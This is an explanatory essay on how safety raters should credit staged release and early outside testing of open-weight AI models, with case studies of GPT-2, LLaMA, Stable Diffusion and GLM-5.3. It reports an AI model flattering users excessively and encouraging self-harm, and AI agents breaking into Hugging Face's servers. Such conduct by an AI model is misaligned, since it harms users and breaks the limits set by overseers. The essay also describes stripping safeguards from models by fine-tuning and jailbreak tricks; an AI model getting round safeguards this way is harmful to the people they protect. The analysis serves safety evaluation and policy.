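# Crediting staged release and early outside testing when rating open-weight AI developers

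## What staged release and early outside testing mean for open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, either by publishing smaller versions first or by publishing the weights last. Pre-release external access means letting outsiders test a model before its weights are public. Developers have offered both as safety measures since 2019, and anyone who rates developers' safety practices has to decide how much credit to give them.

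### Why nobody can take weights back

A model's weights are the many numbers that determine which output it produces from an input, such as a question. Training on numerous examples sets their values, according to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Other developers publish the file that contains the weights.

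*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights. Many releases that developers call "open" leave out the training data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the weights as the component that matters most for governance.

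Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own machines, on rented cloud servers or on a hosting platform. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that, by default, the developer cannot see any of this use. The developer also cannot withdraw access. It can ask a download site to take the file down, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point where anyone could stop the distribution. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler, Moulange and colleagues, 2023) notes that a developer can issue a patch but cannot make anyone install it, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason not to.

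A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release the way it can a model it hosts. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, then restored the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe that OpenAI could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. Anyone running an open-weight model can also switch off the filters around it, and fine-tuning can remove its trained refusal of harmful requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered to remove these refusals.

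In a letter against prohibiting open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), supporters accept that the original developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The largest models usually need commercial data centres, where a takedown request has some effect, and companies that host models for others know which ones they are serving. But only the hosts have that leverage, and it does not extend to copies on private hardware.

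A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this asymmetry a defining feature of the problem. Any safety measure that relies on the developer's control has to come before the weights are released, which is why people are interested in staged release.

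### The steps of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. One of them, "gradual or staged release", describes the order of release over time rather than a degree of access. For rating purposes, it is clearer to treat staging as a way of moving through the levels. Seven levels of access cover what open-weight developers do in practice.

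| Step | Who can use the model | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | All of it |
| Outside testers | Evaluators or specialists whom the developer picks | Can log use and end the test; if testers receive the weights, control rests on the contract and on the testers' security |
| Approved users | People or organisations that have passed the developer's vetting | Can monitor, update and revoke; cannot fully prevent account sharing |
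| Public service | Anyone, through a website or API | Can filter, monitor, limit the rate of use, block accounts, update or shut down |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Users who train the model further on the developer's servers | As for a public service, plus sight of the training data; altered versions stay on the developer's servers |
| Gated download | Approved people, who receive the weights | Chooses the first recipients and sets licence terms; cannot recall a copy |
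| Open download | Anyone | Can stop distributing the file; has no hold on copies |

The developer decides who gets access at each step. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulating bodies run the tiers instead.

For a rater, a developer's control over a model ends at gated download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (Zhang, 2026) puts that point one step later, when the weights become publicly available. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism once people have the file, because the developer cannot see whether they forward it, though she adds that it is still a barrier. Meta's LLaMA, which was meant for approved researchers, leaked this way in March 2023.

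"Gated access", meaning access only for people or bodies the developer has approved, thus covers two very different situations. The developer can cut off approved users at any time if they work through its service, but not once they have downloaded the weights. A release note that mentions gating without specifying which kind leaves out the more important information.

During a preview, people can use a model through the developer's service before its weights are public. The developer learns what ordinary users ask for and which tricks get past the safeguards, but not what people will do once they can remove the safeguards. Hosted fine-tuning comes closer to the conditions of open release. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer using it as a step towards open release would normally leave the training data unrestricted to observe realistic misuse, and that malicious users would then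 have little reason to disguise what they were doing. But a malicious user who knows the weights are coming soon can wait and do the work where nobody is logging it. The same is true of previews, so a preview with little observed misuse is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish.

Researchers have also proposed intermediate steps that do not yet exist at scale, such as splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's server, tying it to particular hardware, or releasing it in encrypted form. Casper and colleagues are doubtful about most of them. For instance, existing encryption frameworks are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has well over a hundred billion.

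### Four practices that share one name

Developers and commentators use "staged release" for at least four different things.

A developer can stage a release by publishing the weights of a small model, watching what happens, and then publishing larger ones, as OpenAI did with the four sizes of its text generator GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. Each publication is irreversible, but the developer limits how much capability it releases at each stage. What it learns from the small model is useful only to the extent that the larger one behaves like it.

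A developer can offer the full-strength model as a hosted service, to approved users or to everybody, before releasing the weights. One technical specialist interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described the sequence as research papers, then an API or playground, then weights. This approach depends on keeping the weights secure until their release. Stability AI began this way with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

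In a dated hold, the developer announces the model but delays publishing the weights for a stated time. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai said that its GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay the weights by two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai combined the hold with limited access by letting selected security partners use the model in the meantime. The education company DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable security models.

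Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, describe the same release a little differently. They write that the company published the full weights only once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. A developer that commits to a date releases the weights that day whatever the tests find, while one that makes release conditional on the tests withholds the weights if the results are bad. When a hold lasts exactly as long as the developer announced, an observer cannot tell from the timing which commitment applied.

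A developer may offer a model as a closed product and release its weights only after replacing it with a better one. By then, the developer may have a long record of how people used and abused the old model, and competitors may have released better models. Both make releasing the weights safer. But the delay is due more to the product cycle than to any safety plan, and the developer would probably have waited just as long without considering misuse.

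It is hard to tell from developers' own documents how often they do any of this. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and several image and video generators. They warn that developers may have taken steps they did not report. Their category also centres on technical methods such as split deployment, so they may not have counted ordinary previews.

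### Outside testing without a stage

Pre-release external access lets outsiders look for dangers in a model before its release, which none of those four practices requires. The testers may be an external evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards) or a government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

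A developer can stage a release without early outside testing, or arrange the testing without staging the release. It might give an institute a month with the model under a confidentiality agreement, then announce the model and publish the weights on the same morning. Specialists would have had a chance to object, but the public would see no stages. Another developer might run a three-month public preview with a million users and never ask anyone to check whether the model helps with a biological weapon. GLM-5.3 had some of both, which makes it a tempting example but a confusing one, because credit for the two weeks of staging and credit for testing by security partners rest on different facts.

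The kind of access outside testers get matters as much as when they get it. Someone testing through a chat window sees the model with its safeguards in place, but anyone can alter the model once its weights are released. Tse and colleagues therefore hold that audits of open-weight models need full access to the weights and internal states. They also hold that developers should treat tests under adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to show what a model can do without its safeguards, as a necessary step before release.

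### The trouble with scorecards built for closed models

A safety scorecard is a published table in which an outside rater grades AI developers on their safety practices. The rater usually gives points, or credit, for each practice and adds them up to a score or letter grade. For a company that hosts its own models, obvious items include whether it monitors for misuse, whether it can block an abusive account or roll back a faulty version, and whether it restricts access when a model crosses a danger threshold.

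Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot restrict access to those copies, monitor their use or reverse the release. Tse and colleagues ran into this when they adapted a general risk framework for open weights, because many of its protocols assumed that the developer could do these things. Marking all such items zero is accurate in a way, but it gives a careful open-weight developer nearly the same grade as a careless one. Dropping the items makes both look better than they should. The remaining option is to look more closely at what the developer did while it still had control, and staged release and outside testing are the most visible things it can do in that period.

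In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators also designed current practice largely around closed models. They set out four criteria better suited to open weights. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, all released from 2025 through April 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none. Because practice is so uneven and there is no common standard for when to publish weights, one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly, as Özcan and colleagues observe.

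A rater also needs some idea of a release's marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as the extent to which the release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Low marginal risk does not by itself justify a release. NTIA cautions that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another one.

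The value of a delay depends heavily on marginal risk. If people can already download an equally capable model, two more weeks protect hardly anyone, but delaying the first model of its kind may give defenders time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. Marginal risk is hard to measure. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse in 2024 and found that past studies did not clearly assess it in most cases. Tse and colleagues worry that small increases in risk can also accumulate over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable by itself.

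The rater therefore has three questions to answer about any particular release. The first is whether the step deserves any credit, since the weights end up public either way. The second is how much credit it deserves, since a two-week hold, a leaky gated download and a month of testing by a government institute improve safety by very different amounts. The third is whether the step happened as the developer describes, since the developer's own announcement is often the only record.

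## What GPT-2 and LLaMA showed about releasing in stages

The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full model could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a much smaller version because it worried about malicious uses. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, which in computer security means keeping a newly found flaw quiet for a time so that defenders can patch their systems. In a later comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) gave phishing emails as an example of what it had feared.

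### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI does not seem to have had a release schedule in February. MIT Technology Review reported that the company first withheld the model and only in May adopted what it called a "staged release". By November OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan", which makes the sequence sound more deliberate than it was.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published with the weights |
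|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | 23% | A set of texts written by larger versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million (about 1.5 billion) | 100% | A stronger detector and the findings of the whole exercise |

OpenAI said it released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects of each stage before the next. But every stage was an open download, so OpenAI had to look for misuse from the outside, in public discussion and in any code or documentation people circulated.

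### What the partners studied and found

Much of what OpenAI learned came from four research institutions that agreed to study the model. In August, OpenAI reported that they were analysing both the newly published 774M version and the still-unreleased full-size version. Outside researchers therefore had access to the full GPT-2 model before its release, in addition to the smaller versions released in stages. OpenAI also wrote a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models between organisations and published it for others to reuse.

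Of the four partners, Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned on a specialised dataset.

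Early research at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of GPT-2's samples to imitate how a disinformation operation would work, so the 72% reflects the model's output after human selection. OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

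Researchers at Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the sizes on a ten-point scale. The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small gap between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. That reasoning is sound for the last step, since nobody could undo the August release of the 774M model, but weak for the sequence as a whole. Most of the gain in credibility came between the 355M and 774M models, and OpenAI itself had released the 774M model three months before the full one. A developer that always compares a model with its own previous release can justify almost anything by making the stages small enough, and Tse and colleagues worry about this accumulation of small steps. The fairer baseline for a rater is what others had published when the sequence began.

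Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the models could produce propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on this output, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. Of the partner studies, this one came closest to the conditions of open release, because the researchers altered the model as a malicious user would.

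The defence that OpenAI itself worked on was detecting machine-written text. In August it estimated that automatic methods were accurate in the low to mid 90s, in percent, and thought that a usable system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. The bar is so high because most text is human. If a website receives 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them written by a machine, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine posts will catch 950 machine posts and wrongly flag 4,950 human ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. At 99.9%, it would flag 999 machine posts and 99 human ones. By November OpenAI had trained a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. It thought the detector still needed to be combined with human judgement and metadata, and acknowledged that publishing it would help people evade it.

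The nine months of GPT-2's staged release therefore made the problem clearer but did not solve it. Responsible disclosure is different because a software vendor can usually write a patch while the researcher keeps the flaw secret, whereas nobody had a comparable fix for convincing machine-written text.

### Whether the findings could have stopped the release

In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could plausibly change this. The plan did not change, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the final release to 5 November.

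But the partners also reported that readers found the text nearly as credible as a newspaper's, that extremists could adapt the model, and that detection fell short of the standard OpenAI had set. OpenAI weighed these findings against the small rise in credibility and the lack of strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, documentation or instances of misuse. It added that it could not know of every threat and that a motivated group could build such a model itself.

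OpenAI may well have been right to publish the full GPT-2 weights, but it never wrote down how bad a finding would have to be to delay or cancel a stage. Without that, a rater cannot tell whether OpenAI checked and was satisfied or would have published anyway. OpenAI (2024) recalled that seeing no significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full weights. In the same comment, it described how it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on a service that OpenAI ran, and said they could not have disrupted the hackers if the weights had been public. OpenAI had no comparable view of GPT-2's users, so the lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence than it seems.

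OpenAI also chose its own partners. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), researchers at Stanford recommended independent audits during a staged release and a neutral board to decide who gets early access. They expected a board to bring in a wider range of uses and to ease the suspicion that testers who publish unflattering results will lose access. GPT-2 gives no sign of that problem, since OpenAI itself publicised Middlebury's finding, but a rater can verify a board's independence more easily than a company's good faith.

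### Other people built the model before the last stage

OpenAI's delay could work only if nobody else published an equivalent model. For about six months nobody did, although by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some organisations held back deliberately. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops AI models, decided in May not to release the large version of GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model called Grover and kept its large versions private while they studied how to detect its output. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345M-parameter version of its own text generator, saying this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

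For a few months, OpenAI's restraint in staging GPT-2's release served as a reference point for its competitors, though no rule compelled them to follow it. This was probably the most valuable effect of the staging, and a rater who looks only at how the delay affected GPT-2 itself would miss it.

The restraint ended in August, shortly after OpenAI published the 774M version, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter replication. Two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling did the work. In *OpenGPT-2*, the group estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and noted that slower methods would cost much less. On most test datasets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

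Gokaslan and colleagues relied on work that others had published. They adapted Grover's code and kept nearly all its settings. They rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, as OpenAI's paper had outlined. To convert text into the units the model reads, they used the encoder that OpenAI had released with the small versions of GPT-2. An early release can therefore make the withheld model easier to copy, so a rater should ask what a developer publishes during a delay besides the smaller weights.

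Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that it was not. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so releasing one would help defenders. By November OpenAI also gave easier detection as a reason for publishing the full weights. The first argument goes a little too far, because a model that two students can rebuild for $50,000 is still out of reach for a spammer without the money or patience. The group removed that barrier by putting its model online. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his account of rebuilding the same model, Connor Leahy complains repeatedly about Google's documentation and error messages, which suggests that the work was frustrating even for a capable programmer.

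A rater can therefore treat a delay as protective until an equally capable model is available for download, which happens later than the point when someone could have built one. For GPT-2, such a model became available in August. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models in the meantime, but said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last wait, of more than two months, had some use as a demonstration but offered very little protection.

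### LLaMA's gate lasted a week

Meta took a different route with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. On 24 February 2023 it announced that researchers could apply for the weights and that it would decide case by case. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that government officials and members of civil society could also get approval. Meta restricted who could download the weights, rather than who could use the models through a service.

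On Friday 3 March, a BitTorrent link to Meta's LLaMA model appeared on the message board 4chan and spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Someone asked Meta on GitHub to add the link to the company's own project page. Meta later sent copyright takedown requests to sites that carried the model.

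Meta's spokesperson replied that some people had tried to get round the approval process, and that the company still believed its strategy balanced responsibility with openness. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, disagreed, telling CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who went looking for it.

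After a leak, the people who still respect access restrictions are those who would have caused little trouble without them. When LLaMA leaked, a university researcher whose application Meta had refused or not yet answered still had no lawful copy, while someone planning a spam campaign could download the model from the torrent. Meta also lost the benefits of restricting access, which were knowing who had the model and having some prospect of hearing what they found.

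How much harm followed is harder to establish. CyberScoop thought that spam and disinformation were well within reach, but that adapting LLaMA to more dangerous work would take a fair amount of technical skill. For scoring, the harm matters less than the security. LLaMA's access restrictions held for about a week, and a rater would be wrong to treat them as a lasting safeguard just because the licence described one. In its comment to NTIA, Hugging Face listed LLaMA with GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion as staged releases of weights. The label fits LLaMA loosely, since an anonymous message-board user, rather than Meta, made the weights public.

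### Stable Diffusion and the size of the gate

Stability AI had run into the same trouble half a year earlier with Stable Diffusion. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* opened "the first stage of the release" to researchers, who could download the weights from Hugging Face after approval. The company also had more than 10,000 beta testers producing 1.7 million images a day. According to ActuIA, a French publication on AI, the announcement came on 10 August 2022, the first stage included about 1,000 researchers, and the public release followed on 22 August.

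The beta testers used the model through a Discord server, while the researchers could have a copy of the weights. According to *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the weights reached 4chan before the public release, and people there used the model to make pornographic fakes of celebrities. The entry relies on a single news report and dates the incident to 17 August. That date is hard to reconcile with Solaiman's figure of 12 days between the first hosted release and the leak, which would put the leak on 22 August if she counted from the announcement. If the earlier date is right, the weights stayed restricted for a week, as LLaMA's did.

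OpenAI gave its four partners the full GPT-2, and its reports on the project mention no leak from them. Part of the difference from LLaMA may be the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak would be about 0.4% with four recipients and about 63% with a thousand. That rate is only an assumption, and real recipients differ in how careful they are, but the number of people holding a file affects the security of a gated download as much as the wording of the agreement does. A developer that wants many outsiders to try a model can give a few of them the weights and the rest hosted access.

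Stability AI changed the release between the two stages. Its post *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a safety classifier that removed unwanted images by default, though users could readily adjust the classifier. The weights had barely changed, since the public version (v1.4) had only a few more training steps than the researchers' version (v1.3). The company wrote that it had drawn on data from the beta tests, but in the post it gave no test results and named no finding that had led to either safeguard.

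Solaiman, who led the writing of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, noted that substantial research on a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. In twelve days, a thousand researchers and more than ten thousand testers produced many images but, judging by the company's announcements, no published study. GPT-2's four partners produced figures that people can still dispute. A stage yields evidence only if someone is assigned to study it, and a rater can check this by looking for the names of those who studied it and what they published.

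### What has changed since

In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API instead of releasing the weights in stages, partly to earn money and partly because it could change access if the model proved harmful. Solaiman's survey of releases up to 2022 found that closed or limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2, and that models with more than six billion parameters tended to be closed, especially at large companies. By then, staged release often meant gradually widening access to a service, with no plan to publish the weights.

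Competitors still catch up with closed models. Hugging Face observed in 2024 that every recent prominent closed model had been followed by an open one of comparable quality. Its example was GPT-3, which was followed in 2022 by Meta's OPT and by BLOOM, from the BigScience research group. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the GPT-3 example is well documented. GPT-3's lead lasted about two years, compared with six months for GPT-2.

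Expectations for testing have risen too. In 2019 Middlebury's fine-tuning work was one of four partner projects. By 2024 OpenAI was telling NTIA that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI had also come to see delay as a way to give operators of critical infrastructure time to prepare for a model that posed severe risks. A developer could warn them or limit access to its API before a wide release.

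Delaying a release to give people time to prepare suits software flaws much better than it suited fake news. A company that learns of a flaw can repair it within days or weeks, but more notice would not have taught readers in 2019 to spot GPT-2's prose. The hold on GLM-5.3 concerned software flaws, so defenders could use the time to make repairs. GPT-2's partners and their published results remain a useful model for a rater, but the benefit of its nine-month delay is little evidence of how much a delay would help today.

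## Deciding whether these steps deserve credit at all

GPT-2's delay lasted about six months and LLaMA's access restrictions about a week, and both models' weights then became permanently public. A rater could reasonably conclude that staging only delays release, and give no points for it. People who favour credit answer that a developer can learn during the delay that it should not publish, and that others can prepare for the release.

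### The case for credit

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues recommend staged-release impact testing, in which the developer offers progressively larger versions of a model through an API. Before offering each larger version, it monitors how people use the current one, studies the effects and adds safety measures. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, the developer keeps all the weights private until testing ends and can still abandon the release.

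If a developer has to add many safety measures between stages to keep harm down, Seger and colleagues take this as a solid sign that open release would lead to malicious use, because anyone with the weights could get round those measures. A stage with few problems is weaker evidence of safety, as with any preview, so staged release is better at finding reasons to keep a model closed than at showing that it is safe to open.

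*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the AI developer Thinking Machines published in July 2026 after releasing its open-weight Inkling models, recommends that developers choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. Defenders get early use of the model to find and patch weaknesses, and some also get to fine-tune it to build tools that detect attacks. Vetted safety researchers get access to its internals, and the public gets monitored access, which shows what kinds of misuse to expect later. The company says that the sequence need not end in open weights, and that the stages must move quickly or the defenders' lessons will be out of date. The argument suits its business, because it runs a hosted fine-tuning service, which is one of the stages it recommends. The company also admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

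Tse and colleagues say more about when a developer should stage a release. They sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after release, including risk from versions that other people have modified.

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation, basic safety practices and a way to receive reports of problems |
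| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take measures to reduce it | Restrict or stage the release, for example through access for vetted researchers, gated access for specific uses, or a hosted service while it evaluates publishing the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line in an area such as cyber offence or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

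Tse and colleagues assign a model to a zone by weighing how dangerous its capabilities are, who could use them, and in what setting against society's resilience, or its ability to withstand and recover from the harm. The same model can therefore be yellow one year and green the next. They also want stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones. But they give no numbers and recommend an overall judgement, so two careful raters could put the same model in different zones.

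Under this scheme, staging could earn credit only in the yellow zone, because it is unnecessary in the green zone and insufficient in the red one. Yellow-zone risk is tolerable only while the measures are in force, and publishing the weights ends many of them. Staging therefore reduces the risk only if the model becomes green during the staged release, either because tests show that it is less dangerous than the developer feared or because defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. Otherwise, the developer has only postponed the risk.

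Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that openness should be proportional to demonstrated safety. They expect open access to remain appropriate for most models. For frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. They accept that some models may never qualify for release.

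### What a stage is worth

These arguments combine several claims that a simple formula can separate. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established method:

value of a stage = p × s × H − D

- p is the chance that the stage reveals a disqualifying problem.
- s is the chance that the developer then holds back, by cancelling the release or by postponing it until it has fixed the problem.
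- H is the added harm that holding back avoids.
- D is the cost of the delay, which everyone pays whether or not the stage finds anything.

Suppose p is 5%, s is 50%, H is 1,000 and D is 10, with H and D in the same arbitrary units of harm. The developer holds back after one stage in forty, and the stage is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = +15. If H is only 200, the stage is worth 5 − 10 = −5. With these values of p, s and D, the stage has zero net value when H is 400.

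A change in any of the four terms can reverse the answer, and each change corresponds to a real dispute.

| What the sceptic claims | p | s | H | D | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting case) | 5% | 50% | 1,000 | 10 | +15 |
| The stage will find hardly anything new | 1% | 50% | 1,000 | 10 | −5 |
| The developer will publish anyway | 5% | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | −5 |
| People can already download something similar | 5% | 50% | 200 | 10 | −5 |
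| Waiting hurts defenders and researchers | 5% | 50% | 1,000 | 30 | −5 |

The formula covers only cases where the developer holds back. Early access can also help when the release goes ahead, because defenders may use the time to fix flaws. Adding a term B for that benefit gives p × s × H + B − D. With H at 200 and B at 8, the stage is worth 5 + 8 − 10 = +3, so it is worthwhile even though it would rarely stop a release. The hold on GLM-5.3 could have had this benefit, but GPT-2's delay had hardly any.

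### Whether a stage finds anything

One objection to staged release comes from the debate about closed models. If a developer tests thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, leaves a safety margin in case its tests have missed something, makes its safeguards hard to break and monitors use, staging would reveal little more. Most new models are also only slightly more capable than the last one, so there is seldom a large jump in capability for staging to soften. The usual reply is that few if any developers carry out all these precautions well, and that staging will matter more once small gains in capability could make catastrophic misuse possible.

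The objection is much weaker for open-weight models, because strong safeguards and monitoring do not remain in place once someone downloads the model, leaving only the tests and the safety margin.

Good testing before a staged release reduces the number of problems left for the stage to catch. Suppose one model in ten has a disqualifying problem and a stage detects half of the problems that reach it. If the developer has done no useful testing, p is 5%. If its own tests have already caught four problems in five, p falls to about 1%, as in the second row of the table. Thorough testing and staging are partial substitutes, so a rater who gives full credit for both counts some of the same protection twice.

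Seger and colleagues warn that developers may prefer "friendly" assessors who share their views or depend on them financially. A stage with such testers has a low p however long it lasts, and so does a preview in which nobody tries fine-tuning.

### Whether the developer would stop

If a developer would release the model no matter what the stage found, s is zero, and the stage has only its downsides and whatever benefit defenders get from the extra time. The hardest term to estimate from outside is s. OpenAI said in 2019 that its partners' findings could change its plans for GPT-2, but they did not.

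OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss is just as ambiguous. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI delayed the model in July for more safety testing. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI studied what a malicious user could get out of it. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using threat-creation tasks and web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises. Compared with other open and closed models, the fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August. A developer that was ready to cancel the release but got reassuring results would have acted this way, and so would one that had already decided to publish. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made the decision under its own internal framework, without outside oversight.

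Better evidence that a developer will hold back a release comes from a closed model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) confirmed that the company was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that a model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. The company had tightened its requirements after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that July. So a large developer will sometimes stop a finished product at a late stage, at least after an embarrassing incident. This is weaker evidence about open-weight developers, who may face competitors that publish similar weights within weeks.

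On the other hand, a company that sells hosted access to a model can keep earning from it without publishing the weights, so it gives up less by stopping than a research group whose whole purpose is to publish. A rater can't work out s from a company's finances, but can ask for a written stopping rule, which GPT-2's release lacked. Thinking Machines said in July 2026 that it planned to publish stop conditions, which would be the right kind of evidence once published.

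### How much harm a pause avoids

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for measuring the marginal risk of open models for any given kind of misuse. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of that risk exists without open models, and examines what defences already deal with it. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

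They worked through two cases in February 2024. For automated discovery of software flaws, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because people can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a specific person and others can then use the fine-tuned model without expertise.

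The second result gives little support for staging the release of image generators. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many of these models run on a phone or a laptop and that stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Open image generators as a class do a lot of harm, but holding back one more would prevent very little of it. Raters therefore need to estimate the harm that a particular release adds, rather than the total harm from such models.

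The cybersecurity result is less convincing now because it assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

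That gap helps to estimate H. Suppose a model would add 200 units of harm each month until a similar one became available for download. An open-weight model that matched the best closed models could be four to seven months ahead of its open competitors, so H would be between 800 and 1,400. With the other terms unchanged, a stage would be worth between +10 and +25. For a model only six weeks ahead, H would be 300 and the stage would be worth −2.5. Staging is therefore most valuable for the few releases that would make a new dangerous capability publicly available.

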